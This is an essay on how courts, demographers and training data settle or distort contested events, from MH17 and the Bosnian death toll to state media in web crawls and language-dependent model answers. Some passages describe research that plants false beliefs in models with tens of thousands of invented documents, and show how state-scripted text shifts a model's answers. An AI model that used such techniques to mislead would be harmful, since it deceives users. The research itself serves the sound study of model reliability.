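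Russia appealed the ICAO decision to the ICJ in September 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia mainly argues that the aviation treaty does not apply during armed conflict, so the Council had no power to decide. It also objects to the Council's standard of proof, its handling of the evidence and its decision to hold Russia responsible for what others did. Foysal argues in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (2025) that the ICJ will have to re-examine both the facts and the law, which it has never fully done in an appeal. The case was still open in November 2026, when Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova accused the investigators and courts of bias and of ignoring Ukraine's role, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report by the Russian state news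 agency ПРАЙМ.

A Russian victory might change very little in the factual record. If the ICJ decided that the treaty doesn't apply in wartime, it would overturn the Council's ruling, but the missile would still have come from the field near Pervomaiskyi. Readers would have reason to doubt the launch site only if the court rejected the physical evidence, and it might decide the appeal without doing so. A model asked about MH17 today can state without hedging that a Buk from Russia shot it down from separatist territory. It should attribute the findings on Russia's legal responsibility to the bodies that made them, mention the appeal, and say that nobody has publicly established who launched the missile.

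### Counting the dead in Bosnia

Courts and investigators could fairly easily establish how many people were on MH17 because the airline had a passenger list, but there is no such list for a war. During the Bosnian war of 1992–1995, the Bosnian government said that about 200,000 people had died, and journalists repeated this figure, and later 250,000, for about a decade. Other estimates ranged from 25,000 to 329,000. The lowest came from George Kenney, a former US diplomat who argued in 1995 that the usual figure wasn't based on a proper count.

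Kenney was right about the missing count but wrong about the total. The wartime figures mixed the dead with the missing, and officials could not check for duplicates or for people who had fled abroad. The government also had a reason to exaggerate, because it wanted other countries to intervene, though it may have believed its own numbers.

Two groups then counted the dead by name. One worked for the prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a UN court in The Hague. Its demographers collected lists of the dead and missing and matched them to the 1991 census so that they counted each person only once. In *War-related Deaths in the 1992–1995 Armed Conflicts in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2005), Ewa Tabeau and Jakub Bijak estimated 102,622 deaths. The other group, the Research and Documentation Center in Sarajevo under Mirsad Tokača, gathered names from families,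 newspapers, graveyards and military records. In 2007 it published a count of 97,207.

A list of names gives a minimum, since some people die without anyone reporting it. To estimate how many are missing, demographers can look at how far separate lists overlap. If list A has *a* names, list B has *b* names and *m* names are on both, the simplest estimate of the total is

N ≈ (a × b) / m.

Suppose one list of the dead has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 people are on both. The estimated total is 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000 deaths. The lists name 800 different people, so about 200 deaths are on neither. The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. If the same families report to both, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. In 2010 Jan Zwierzchowski and Tabeau used a more elaborate version, with more than two lists, and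 estimated 104,732 deaths.

These results are convincing because groups with different employers and different ways of collecting names reached such similar figures. The groups shared some sources, so they were not completely independent. The settled figure for people killed directly by the war is now about 100,000, which leaves out most of those who died of hunger or untreated illness.

The division between soldiers and civilians took longer to establish than the total. Tabeau and Bijak found in 2005 that a slight majority of the dead were civilians, while Tokača's list and the tribunal's later work showed more soldiers than civilians. One difficulty is that some families had registered a dead relative as a soldier to receive a pension. A language model can therefore give a plain answer about how many people died in Bosnia, but it should tell the user which count it is using when it says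 how many were civilians.

Halving the death toll did not weaken the case that Bosnian Serb forces had committed terrible crimes. About two thirds of the people on Tokača's list, and more than four fifths of the civilians, were Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims). The same methods also helped confirm the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. When some people claimed that many of the missing were alive and had registered to vote after the war, the tribunal's demographers compared the list of missing people with the voter lists and found hardly any matches.

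### When a court stops asking for proof

Judges sometimes decide that a fact is so well known that nobody needs to prove it again, which is called judicial notice. A court might take judicial notice of the date of an election or the location of a city. In 2006 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, another UN court, took judicial notice of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.

In the case against Édouard Karemera and two other leaders of Rwanda's former ruling party, prosecutors asked the trial judges to accept without evidence that a genocide against the Tutsi had taken place in 1994. The judges refused, partly because the prosecution would normally have to prove this. Under the tribunal's rules, however, a court "shall not require proof of facts of common knowledge", and in June 2006 the appeal judges held that the genocide was such a fact. They called it "a fact as certain as any other"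 and cited UN reports, scholarly books and the tribunal's own earlier judgments.

The strongest objection is that genocide is a legal category that depends on the killers' intent, so whether it occurred is a conclusion drawn from evidence rather than an observable fact. A defendant might also fear that judges who have accepted that the genocide occurred will be more inclined to convict him. The appeal judges answered that a legal term can describe a fact, and that prosecutors would still have to prove each defendant's own acts and intentions.

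Their answer seems right for Rwanda, because by 2006 the evidence was overwhelming and judges had been testing it in repeated trials since the first genocide conviction in 1998. Judicial notice came twelve years after the killings and recorded a consensus that already existed, so it does not mean that a court can settle the question of genocide early by declaring the answer obvious.

The decision did not establish how many people died, who shot down the plane of President Juvénal Habyarimana on 6 April 1994, or how far ahead anyone had planned the killings. In 2008 the same tribunal convicted Colonel Théoneste Bagosora of genocide but acquitted him of conspiring to commit it. A model can state that there was a genocide against the Tutsi and still treat its planning as a question historians argue about.

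### Whether trials write good history

Hannah Arendt, who reported on the 1961 trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, thought a trial exists "to render justice, and nothing else". On this view, prosecutors who try to teach history will do it badly and may treat the defendant unfairly. Many lawyers and historians have agreed, because a judge has to reach a verdict on one person, while a historian wants to understand a society.

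The anthropologist Richard Ashby Wilson, who interviewed prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and expert witnesses, challenged this in *Writing History in International Criminal Trials* (2011). He argues that international courts often can't avoid history. To prove genocide, a prosecutor has to show what the killers intended, which may require evidence about years of speeches, plans and political alliances. Historians testify for both sides, and lawyers can cross-examine them, which book reviewers can't do. Wilson doesn't claim that the result is always good, since each side uses history to win. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal gradually relied less on sweeping national histories and more on evidence about particular people and places.

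The legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi argued in *Between Impunity and Show Trials* (2002) that by putting a few leaders on trial, a court can make a war look like the work of those individuals and leave out the economic pressures and foreign governments that helped cause it. But if the court lets a defendant such as the former Serbian president Slobodan Milošević argue about those causes, it gives him a platform for his own version of events. Barrie Sander's *Doing Justice to History* (2021) emphasises how much the history in a judgment depends on choices that lawyers and judges made for other reasons, such as which charges to bring.

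Events at the Yugoslavia tribunal support some of these doubts. Its most ambitious trial ended without a verdict because Milošević died in 2006, after four years of hearings. Biljana Plavšić, a former Bosnian Serb president, pleaded guilty to persecution under a deal in which prosecutors dropped the charge of genocide. The deal gives historians almost no evidence about whether that charge was true.

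Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different claims. Courts are much worse at explaining why a war began than at answering narrow questions, such as who moved a missile launcher on a particular morning. They are very good at the narrow questions because they can compel witnesses to testify and let opposing lawyers challenge the evidence. Even then, they stop once they have enough for a verdict, as the Dutch judges did when they decided they did not need to investigate whether a Buk missile could make a U-turn.

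A model should treat a conviction after a fair trial as strong evidence for the facts that the court needed in order to convict. The background chapter of the same judgment deserves about as much trust as a good history book, and historians may fairly disagree with it. An acquittal needs the most care. In 2016 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić of genocide at Srebrenica, but acquitted him of genocide in other Bosnian towns in 1992. The judges were not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the killers in those towns had intended to destroy a group. But they had no doubt that Serb forces had murdered and expelled large numbers of people there, and they convicted him of crimes against humanity for it.

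## What training data contain on live and on settled events

After demographers halved the accepted death toll of the Bosnian war, newspapers did not change the articles that gave the old figure. A large collection of web text will therefore contain both figures. How often each appears depends on who wrote about the war and when, how many sites copied them, and which of those sites allowed a developer's crawler to collect their pages.

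Nobody outside the companies can count how much of the main commercial chatbots' training data covers live or settled events, because the developers do not publish the data. Researchers instead study public collections, above all Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages going back to 2008. Filtered versions of Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's first Llama model, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Newer models may use a different mix.

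Public training datasets do not label their documents by event, so the comparison below relies on separate studies of news, scholarship and web crawls, and in places on common knowledge about how each kind of text is produced.

| | Text from the first weeks | Text from the following decades |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Large but brief if the world's press is interested; otherwise small | A trickle in most years, with bursts at verdicts and inquiry reports |
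| Kind of source | News reports, official statements, social media posts | Judgments, official reports, books, journal articles, encyclopedia entries |
| Repetition | High, because many outlets run the same agency report | Lower, though reference works borrow from one another |
| Language | Local languages, plus English if foreign reporters come | Often a separate literature in each country's language |
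| Date | Within days of the event | Spread over many years |

A model trained this year has text from both columns on Katyn, but only from the first on a war that began last spring.

### News in days, history in decades

Coverage of even a very big story rises and falls within about two weeks. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) sorted 4.2 million online articles from 815 national and local outlets into stories and found 98 "media storms" between April 2020 and December 2021. A storm had to last at least a week, and at least five outlets had to give it 3% or more of their coverage over some three-day period. The median storm lasted 11 days and produced 156 articles in 74 outlets. Coverage peaked most often on the first day, and on average it fell steadily until day ten and then more slowly.

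Thirteen of the storms peaked on day 15 or later, and eight of those led up to an expected event, such as a verdict or an election. Coverage of the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who murdered George Floyd, peaked 48 days after it began, when the jury found him guilty. So a finding can get its own burst of publicity if journalists know when to expect it. The study can't show how that burst usually compares with coverage of the original event, because it linked two articles only if they appeared less than eight days apart. An inquiry report published two years after a disaster would count as a new story.

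Most topics stay prominent in the news only briefly. *What Gets Media Attention and How Media Attention Evolves Over Time* (2017) tracked the ten most covered topics in each of 196 countries. A topic stayed on a country's list for 2.38 days on average, and 69% of appearances lasted a single day, but terrorism stayed on Syria's list for 104 days.

Some academic work appears soon after an event, because scientists and social scientists can start at once if their existing methods suit it. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) examines how fast researchers responded to 25 societal crises, from Hurricane Katrina to the release of ChatGPT, which 111,646 publications mentioned within three years. According to *Quantifying the evolution of a scientific topic* (2015), the yearly number of papers about the Chornobyl nuclear accident grew for three years after it happened in 1986 and then declined.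 A smaller peak followed in 2009, partly because an American journal had printed translated chapters of a Russian book from 2007.

Historians take much longer. In *What years do historians write about?*, Ben Schmidt (2013) collected the years that appear in the titles of about 30,000 history dissertations listed by the American Historical Association. The median year had stayed at 1900 since the mid-1980s, and a dissertation on the 1970s, then 40 years in the past, counted as unusually recent. At that rate, an event from 2024 will still be an unusually recent topic for a doctorate in the 2060s. Schmidt's list is incomplete, and other historians are quicker, since books on a war often come out within a few years. Even so, a model trained in the first decade after an event will have learned very little from historians who have worked in the archives.

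Official reports fill part of the gap because they keep returning to old cases. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) examines documents from the UN's disaster-reduction office. Only 67 of the documents with a known date came out before 2000, but 778 of the 3,485 dated event records from the full collection (22%) concern disasters before that year. Each record is a mention, so a disaster used as the standard example in 50 reports counts 50 times, and one never used as an example may not appear.

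### What survives the crawl and the clean-up

Pages about older events also have more chances to enter the data. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) lists the 60 Common Crawl releases, from 2014 to 2023, used to train a European model. A page about an event on New Year's Day 2018 could be in 52 of them, while a page about an event in November 2023 could be in only one.

Developers then remove near-duplicate pages. This removes many reprints of the same agency report but leaves reworded versions, and it can delete corrections. *TiC-LM* (2025) divides 2.9 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text into 114 monthly batches and removes duplicates only within each month, partly because removing them across months can discard an updated page in which only a few key facts have changed. Suppose a news site changes the death toll at Port Alder from 40 to 113 in an otherwise identical article. Software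 that compares whole pages may treat the two versions as duplicates and keep the one with 40.

Rewording a report also takes less effort than it used to. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined three public training collections and found that the estimated probability that a document is AI-written rises sharply in recent years. A live event today probably produces many more paraphrases of the first reports than the loss of MH17 did in 2014.

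The mix of languages matters most for events in small countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the million most visited websites are mainly in English. Japanese and Spanish come next, with about 6% each. Common Crawl has a broadly similar mix. If a ferry terminal blows up in a country whose language has a few million speakers, much of what a model learns about it may come from foreign outlets that relied on one news agency, because the local reporters who went to the hospitals wrote in a language that makes up a tiny part of the data.

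### Which news sites shut crawlers out

Most news sites have a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages they may not fetch. Obeying it is voluntary, but earlier tests found that the main AI companies' crawlers generally do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared these files across 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation sites disallowed at least one AI crawler.

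The gap between reputable and misinformation sites in disallowing AI crawlers is recent. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

For a live event such as Port Alder, suppose the web holds 1,000 articles, 600 on reputable sites and 400 on unreliable ones. Assume that the two rates describe complete blocks and that every site has the same number of articles. A crawler could then collect 240 of the reputable articles and about 364 of the unreliable ones. Reputable sites would supply about 40% of the collected articles, compared with 60% of those on the web.

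The real effect may well be smaller. Sites that block one crawler often allow another, so no single developer faces the full 60%. In May 2025, 48.3% of reputable sites and 3.1% of misinformation sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler. Those rates would leave 310 reputable articles and 388 unreliable ones, a reputable share of 44%. Some sites also block AI crawlers directly, regardless of what their robots.txt file says. About a quarter of reputable sites and a quarter of misinformation sites rejected requests that carried the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

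Licensing deals bring some of the best reporting back into training data, at least for the company that pays. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* among papers that admit OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly block others. Developers also filter text for quality. One common filter scores educational value, and the share of web text that passes it rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But such a filter measures how a page is written, so a polished ministry white paper could easily pass it.

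Older archives also still hold text from sites that now block crawlers, because a block doesn't remove pages already copied. More than 20% of the text that one popular collection gathered before 2024 came from sites that have since blocked Common Crawl. Some developers remove this text voluntarily. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers of an open Swiss model went back through all the earlier crawls and deleted every site that now blocks any of a list of AI crawlers. The archives don't help with live events, though. They contain what newspapers wrote about MH17 in 2014, but they can't contain an article about an explosion that happened after the newspaper blocked crawlers.

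Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained small models on the same collection with and without the sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which made up 8% of the text. The average score on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning was 42.5% with those sites and 42.8% without them. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave 42.6%. The researchers think copies made up for the loss, since the remaining data still included *New York Times* passages republished on other sites. However, the model trained without the blocked sites was worse at recognising deliberately falsified facts. None of the tests covered events a few weeks old, when fewer independent copies exist and false claims are common, so the averages are weak evidence about live events.

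There is some evidence that the mix of sources in training data is changing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that in FineWeb, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, the share of text from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. They do not show that the blocking of crawlers caused the fall. They also report that the share from highly partisan sites grew, but their figures differ between parts of the paper, so the size of the increase is unclear.

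Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German addresses and found that 0.70% to 3.82% had opted out, depending on the country. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, most of those opt-outs were defaults set by a shop platform or hosting company. So when a crawl leaves out a newspaper's report, it usually still includes the blogs that argue about it.

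### Text that a government wrote

A government that wants people to read its account of an event has no reason to charge for it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies in *Nature*, examines how much of this text ends up in training data and how it affects the models trained on it.

Their first study used CulturaX, a public collection that comes largely from Common Crawl. The researchers compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or approved for Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third. Overall, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia.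 Among documents that named political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, where readers might not be able to tell that an official wrote the words. This makes it hard to judge agreement by counting pages, because a thousand pages that repeat one script are a single source. Such pages fail Tucker's test for the same reason that Soviet textbooks on Katyn did.

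Commercial models have evidently learned from such text too. In the second study, the researchers gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is strong evidence that the phrases were in the training data, although it doesn't show how much of the surrounding text was.

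The third study tested whether this kind of text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and continued pretraining separate copies of it on scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked questions about China in Chinese and had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with the original model's. GPT-4o rated the answers of the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles as more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets shifted answers in the same direction, but less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

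The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. They trained their models on the scripted news last, and later training text tends to have more influence than earlier text. A commercial developer would mix the same articles into a far larger body of text.

The sixth study looked at 37 other countries to find out whether China is unusual. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country, so its media could supply much of the text in that language. The researchers put 4,941 questions about these countries to four GPT and Claude models, in English and in the national language, and had a model judge which answer was more favorable to the country and its leaders. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the national-language answer was more favorable. In the countries with the freest press, the answers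 differed little between languages, or the English answer was slightly more favorable.

This last result is a correlation. People who live under a repressive government may praise it online for reasons that have little to do with state media, and the models would learn from that praise too. Waight and colleagues also warn that they could identify only some of the text that the Chinese state influences, that they do not know how companies train their models, and that none of their six studies is decisive on its own. Their case rests on how the studies fit together, and it seems a good one. They replicated three of the studies, including the 37-country comparison, with the newest models available at publication.

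None of the six is about breaking news. But state text probably has an even better chance of entering training data when an event is live, because officials publish on the first day and for free, while people who might contradict them are still looking for witnesses.

### Old battles with separate bibliographies

Wikipedia's language editions can still cite mostly different sources centuries after an event. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) compares how they describe three contested events in Romanian history. The oldest is the Battle of Posada in 1330, between the kingdom of Hungary and Wallachia, a principality in what is now Romania. In February 2026, the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the battle had 119 citations between them, but only two sources appeared in more than one edition.

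The researchers used a language model to classify what each citation supported and had two people check a large sample. In the Romanian article, 91% of citations supported the Romanian version, in which Wallachia heroically defended itself, and 2% supported the Hungarian version, in which the king walked into a treacherous trap. In the Hungarian article, 23% supported the Romanian version and 25% the Hungarian one. In the English article, 32% supported the Romanian version and none supported the Hungarian one.

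For the other two events, the researchers tracked the articles' wording, rather than their sources, from 2005 to 2024. The Turkish article on Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman army in 1462 consistently emphasized his cruelty more than the Romanian one did. Until 2024, the Russian article on the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940 barely mentioned the deportations that followed. That year, its account became markedly more critical of the Soviet Union. The researchers speculate that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed how some Russian editors saw Soviet expansion. A language model produced the scores behind these comparisons, so small changes in them may mean nothing.

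Editors cite books they can read, so the lack of shared sources isn't necessarily a sign of national bias. Hungarian editors presumably cite Hungarian books on uncontested subjects too. The study has no uncontested event for comparison, so it can't show how much of the separation comes from the dispute and how much from language. Native speakers checked the classifications, and they may have shared the national views they were checking for.

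Still, the record of an event nearly 700 years old can be no more mixed than the first week's news. Nobody doubts that the battle took place, but the editions differ over what kind of act it was, and that sort of claim may never be settled. A model that trains on all three editions gets more text for one side than for the other. Going by the percentages, about 60 of the 119 citations support the Romanian version and about 14 support the Hungarian one, but two thirds of those supporting the Romanian version come from the Romanian article.

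## What a model learns from texts that conflict

Web documents contradict each other even on plain matters of fact. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites research in which a quarter of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google brought up conflicting evidence. Much of that text ends up in training data, and what a model learns about a disputed claim depends heavily on how often each version appears there.

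### Seven hundred articles against three hundred

Suppose a shell hits a market during a war between side A and side B. A thousand articles on the attack include the words "the shell came from side", and the next word is A in 700 of them and B in 300. Let *q* be the probability that a model gives to A. For each article, the training program penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word. The average penalty is

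L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The penalty is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a penalty of 0.61. It rises to 0.69 for a model that gives each side 50%, and to 0.93 for one that gives A 95%. If side A did fire the shell, the model at 95% is closest to the truth, but more training on these articles would still pull it back towards 70%.

A model that learns only from frequency therefore assigns A a probability of 70%. If the chatbot picks words in proportion to their probabilities, it blames A in seven conversations out of ten, but if it always picks the most likely word, it blames A every time.

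A careful reader would find out where the articles came from. Suppose the 700 that blame A are all rewrites of reports by two news agencies. Assume also that only A or B could have fired the shell, that the reader starts with no view about which did, and that an independent report names the right side two times in three. Each independent report then doubles the odds that the side it names fired the shell, and rewrites don't change those odds.

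| What the reader finds behind the articles | Odds, A to B | Probability that A fired |
|---|---|---|
| Two agency reports blame A; one press release blames B | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Two agency reports blame A; five reporters who each visited the market blame B | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| The same five reporters blame B, and both agencies quoted the same official | 1 to 16 | 6% |

The frequency learner assigns a 70% probability to A's guilt in all three cases. That estimate can also be far too low. If all thousand articles were independent, the 400 extra reports against A would make its guilt practically certain.

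Removing duplicates changes the model's answer, but not for the right reason. If a developer deleted all but 60 of the agency rewrites and kept the other 300 articles, the model would give A a probability of about 17%. That happens to be close to the reader's answer in the second case, but it would be badly wrong in the first, where the 300 articles are all based on a single press release.

How often a claim appears in real training data can differ greatly from how strong the evidence for it is. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated how often documents in three public collections supported disputed medical claims. In one collection, Dolma, 61% of the relevant documents supported a link between fluoride and cancer, and 31% a link between vaccines and autism. Studies of very large groups of children have not found the vaccine link, so the 31% reflects how much people write about the idea.

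A model also learns which words follow which openings. "According to side A's army" is almost always followed by a claim that side B was to blame, and the reverse is true for side B's army. The same model can therefore produce either version, depending on how a question begins.

### When the wrong answers scatter

A large model learns how often statements appear, and it also learns patterns that hold across many documents. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training by itself favours right answers over equally common wrong ones. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another every error on a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

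Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total for all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share. A model with 86 million weights gave it 59% against random errors, but 49% against errors that followed the consistent rule, which is essentially no preference. When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, models favoured the error in 72% of pairs, rising to 90% at 80 to 20.

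The contrast between random and consistent errors also held in models with up to three billion weights, though the correct solution still came out ahead, at about 56%, against one consistent false rule of a different design. All these models are far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and errors in algebra are very different from errors about a war. But Krestnikov got a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs in which Japan replaced France, Tokyo replaced Paris, and so on throughout.

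An official story that a government repeats consistently resembles the consistent false rule, while rumours resemble the random errors. If the results carry over, pretraining will filter out some of the rumours but not the official story.

Krestnikov also had to withdraw some conclusions from an earlier version of the work, which compared the correct solution with only one wrong one. The models looked much better on that test, preferring the correct solution in 87% of pairs, because they had spread the remaining probability over many possible errors. A chatbot that picks its most likely answer benefits in the same way. If 300 articles put the death toll at Port Alder at 113 and 700 others give twenty different figures, 113 is the most likely single answer, although most articles contradict it. But if all 700 repeat the ministry's figure of 40, the chatbot will answer 40.

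### Formal style and a good record

Two sets of experiments on small models suggest that a model can learn more from a good newspaper than from a gossip site.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. One set might appear in five short biographies written like newspaper articles, and the other in five written like passages from a novel. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on all the biographies, then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

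The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel's for 64% of facts and over the social media version for 61%. It favoured well-spelled text over badly spelled text for 60%, and newspapers and scientific reports about equally often. The effect varied a good deal. The model favoured newspapers over novels for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. Another open model, Pythia 6.9B, favoured newspapers over social media for 77% of facts, and two Chinese models did so for 57% and 60%.

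To find out where the preference came from, the researchers invented two groups of newspapers and varied how much neutral text supported each group's facts. The model favoured neither group when their support was equal. When most of the other text agreed with one group, the model also favoured that group on new facts that no other text mentioned. The researchers then gave the novels nine times as much support as the newspapers, and the model came to favour the novels.

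Formal style seems to help because formal texts usually agree with the rest of the data. That works well when most of the data is right, but while an event is still unfolding, most of the text may repeat an official statement. The model would then be more likely to learn from an outlet that copied the statement than from a local reporter who contradicted it.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, looked at a source's track record. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced many of the names with random aliases. They then trained Pythia 2.8B in two stages:

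1. The model saw definitions that linked an alias to a person, along with questions and answers about the same alias. Each definition began with one of two random six-letter tags, which stood in for sources. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the other never did.
2. The model saw definitions of new aliases with both tags, but no questions and answers to check them against.

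When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag. They call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage, without being designed to, changed how much the model learned from text in the second. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 repeats, and was noticeable only in models with about a billion weights or more.

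The model could also rely too much on a tag. When each tag was 95% reliable, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. On one test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. They used only toy data and left open whether the effect occurs in real pretraining.

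More recent work is less encouraging. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Some of the claims were about recent events, for example that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all, and the model learned the claims equally well in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect somewhat, which fits the findings on formal style. It mattered more that the documents stated the claim directly and were consistent with one another. For most claims, 2,000 to 10,000 documents were enough for the model to learn them.

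Those documents never contradicted each other, so the experiment can't show what happens when a good source and a bad one disagree in the same training data. It does suggest that famous names add little when all the sources give the same account, as they often do in the first days of an event.

Scale has not solved the problem either. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models claims attributed to different sources and measured how much they changed their answers. Bigger and newer models were better at accepting claims that improved an answer and resisting those that made it worse, but no better at giving more weight to reliable sources. This is partly because models judge reliability only moderately well (their ratings of sources had a correlation of 0.41 with outside ratings) and partly because they fail to apply the ratings they give.

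A single rating for each source is too crude because credibility depends on the claim, a problem that *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) takes up. A state news agency may be very reliable on train timetables but useless on the conduct of its own army. Repetition can also outweigh credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse 13 models' preference for governments and newspapers. Both tests supplied the claims after training, so they are only indirect evidence about what models learn in pretraining.

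### The same question in 112 languages

Researchers can't retrain a commercial model on different text to see how its answers change, but they can ask it the same question in another language. The weights stay the same, but a question in Ukrainian makes a continuation typical of Ukrainian text more likely, much as the words "According to side B's army" make side B's account more likely. Waight and colleagues used this method to study press freedom in 37 countries.

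Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested three models on the war in Ukraine. In September 2026, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated how far they agreed with twenty statements, ten times each in 112 languages. The statements came in pairs, one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian. In one pair, for example, the first statement said that NATO's expansion bore substantial responsibility for the full-scale war, and the second said that Russia's expansionist foreign policy did. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the ten pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the ten pro-Russian ones to get a balance between −100 and 100.

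| Language of the question | Balance (lower means more pro-Ukrainian) |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The answers favoured Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but they tended to favour it less in the official languages of countries friendlier to Russia. Chupilkin gave each country a score based on its official languages. Countries with more pro-Russian scores tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), support Ukraine less in UN votes (0.38 across 183 countries) and give Ukraine less aid (−0.71 across 41 donors). All three models showed these patterns, and dropping any one pair of statements made little difference.

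One explanation is that each side's account spread unevenly across languages and from there into training data. Chupilkin considers this plausible but did not trace any account through the data. Some statements may also differ slightly in meaning between languages, because software both translated them and checked the translations.

Poor comprehension could also explain part of the result. A model that barely understood the statements would give both halves of a pair similar scores, which would move the balance towards zero without any Russian influence. This is a real possibility for Sango, which has very little text online. Many languages with little text are spoken in African and Asian countries that abstained at the UN, so poor comprehension might also account for some of the correlation with UN votes. It explains the gap between Ukrainian and Russian much less well, since models are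 trained on plenty of text in both.

Almost all of the twenty statements are about blame, justification or the terms of a fair peace, so differences in the answers don't show that a model gives people different facts. Chupilkin cites an earlier study that tested factual answers, *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (2025) by Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel. They asked ChatGPT how many people had died in particular attacks, using Hebrew and Arabic for one conflict and Turkish and Kurdish for another. It tended to give lower figures in the language of the attacker. The version they used is long out of date, but their result is more worrying than a difference over NATO, because each attack has only one true death toll and at least one of two differing answers must be wrong.

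### Ottoman rule, Ceaușescu and the radio

If answers vary by language because texts conflict, they should vary much less on settled claims. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) found some evidence for this in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*. They chose 14 statements with the help of a historian of the Middle Ages and asked 13 models about them in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models had to answer yes or no, rate their agreement from 1 to 10, and then write a short essay.

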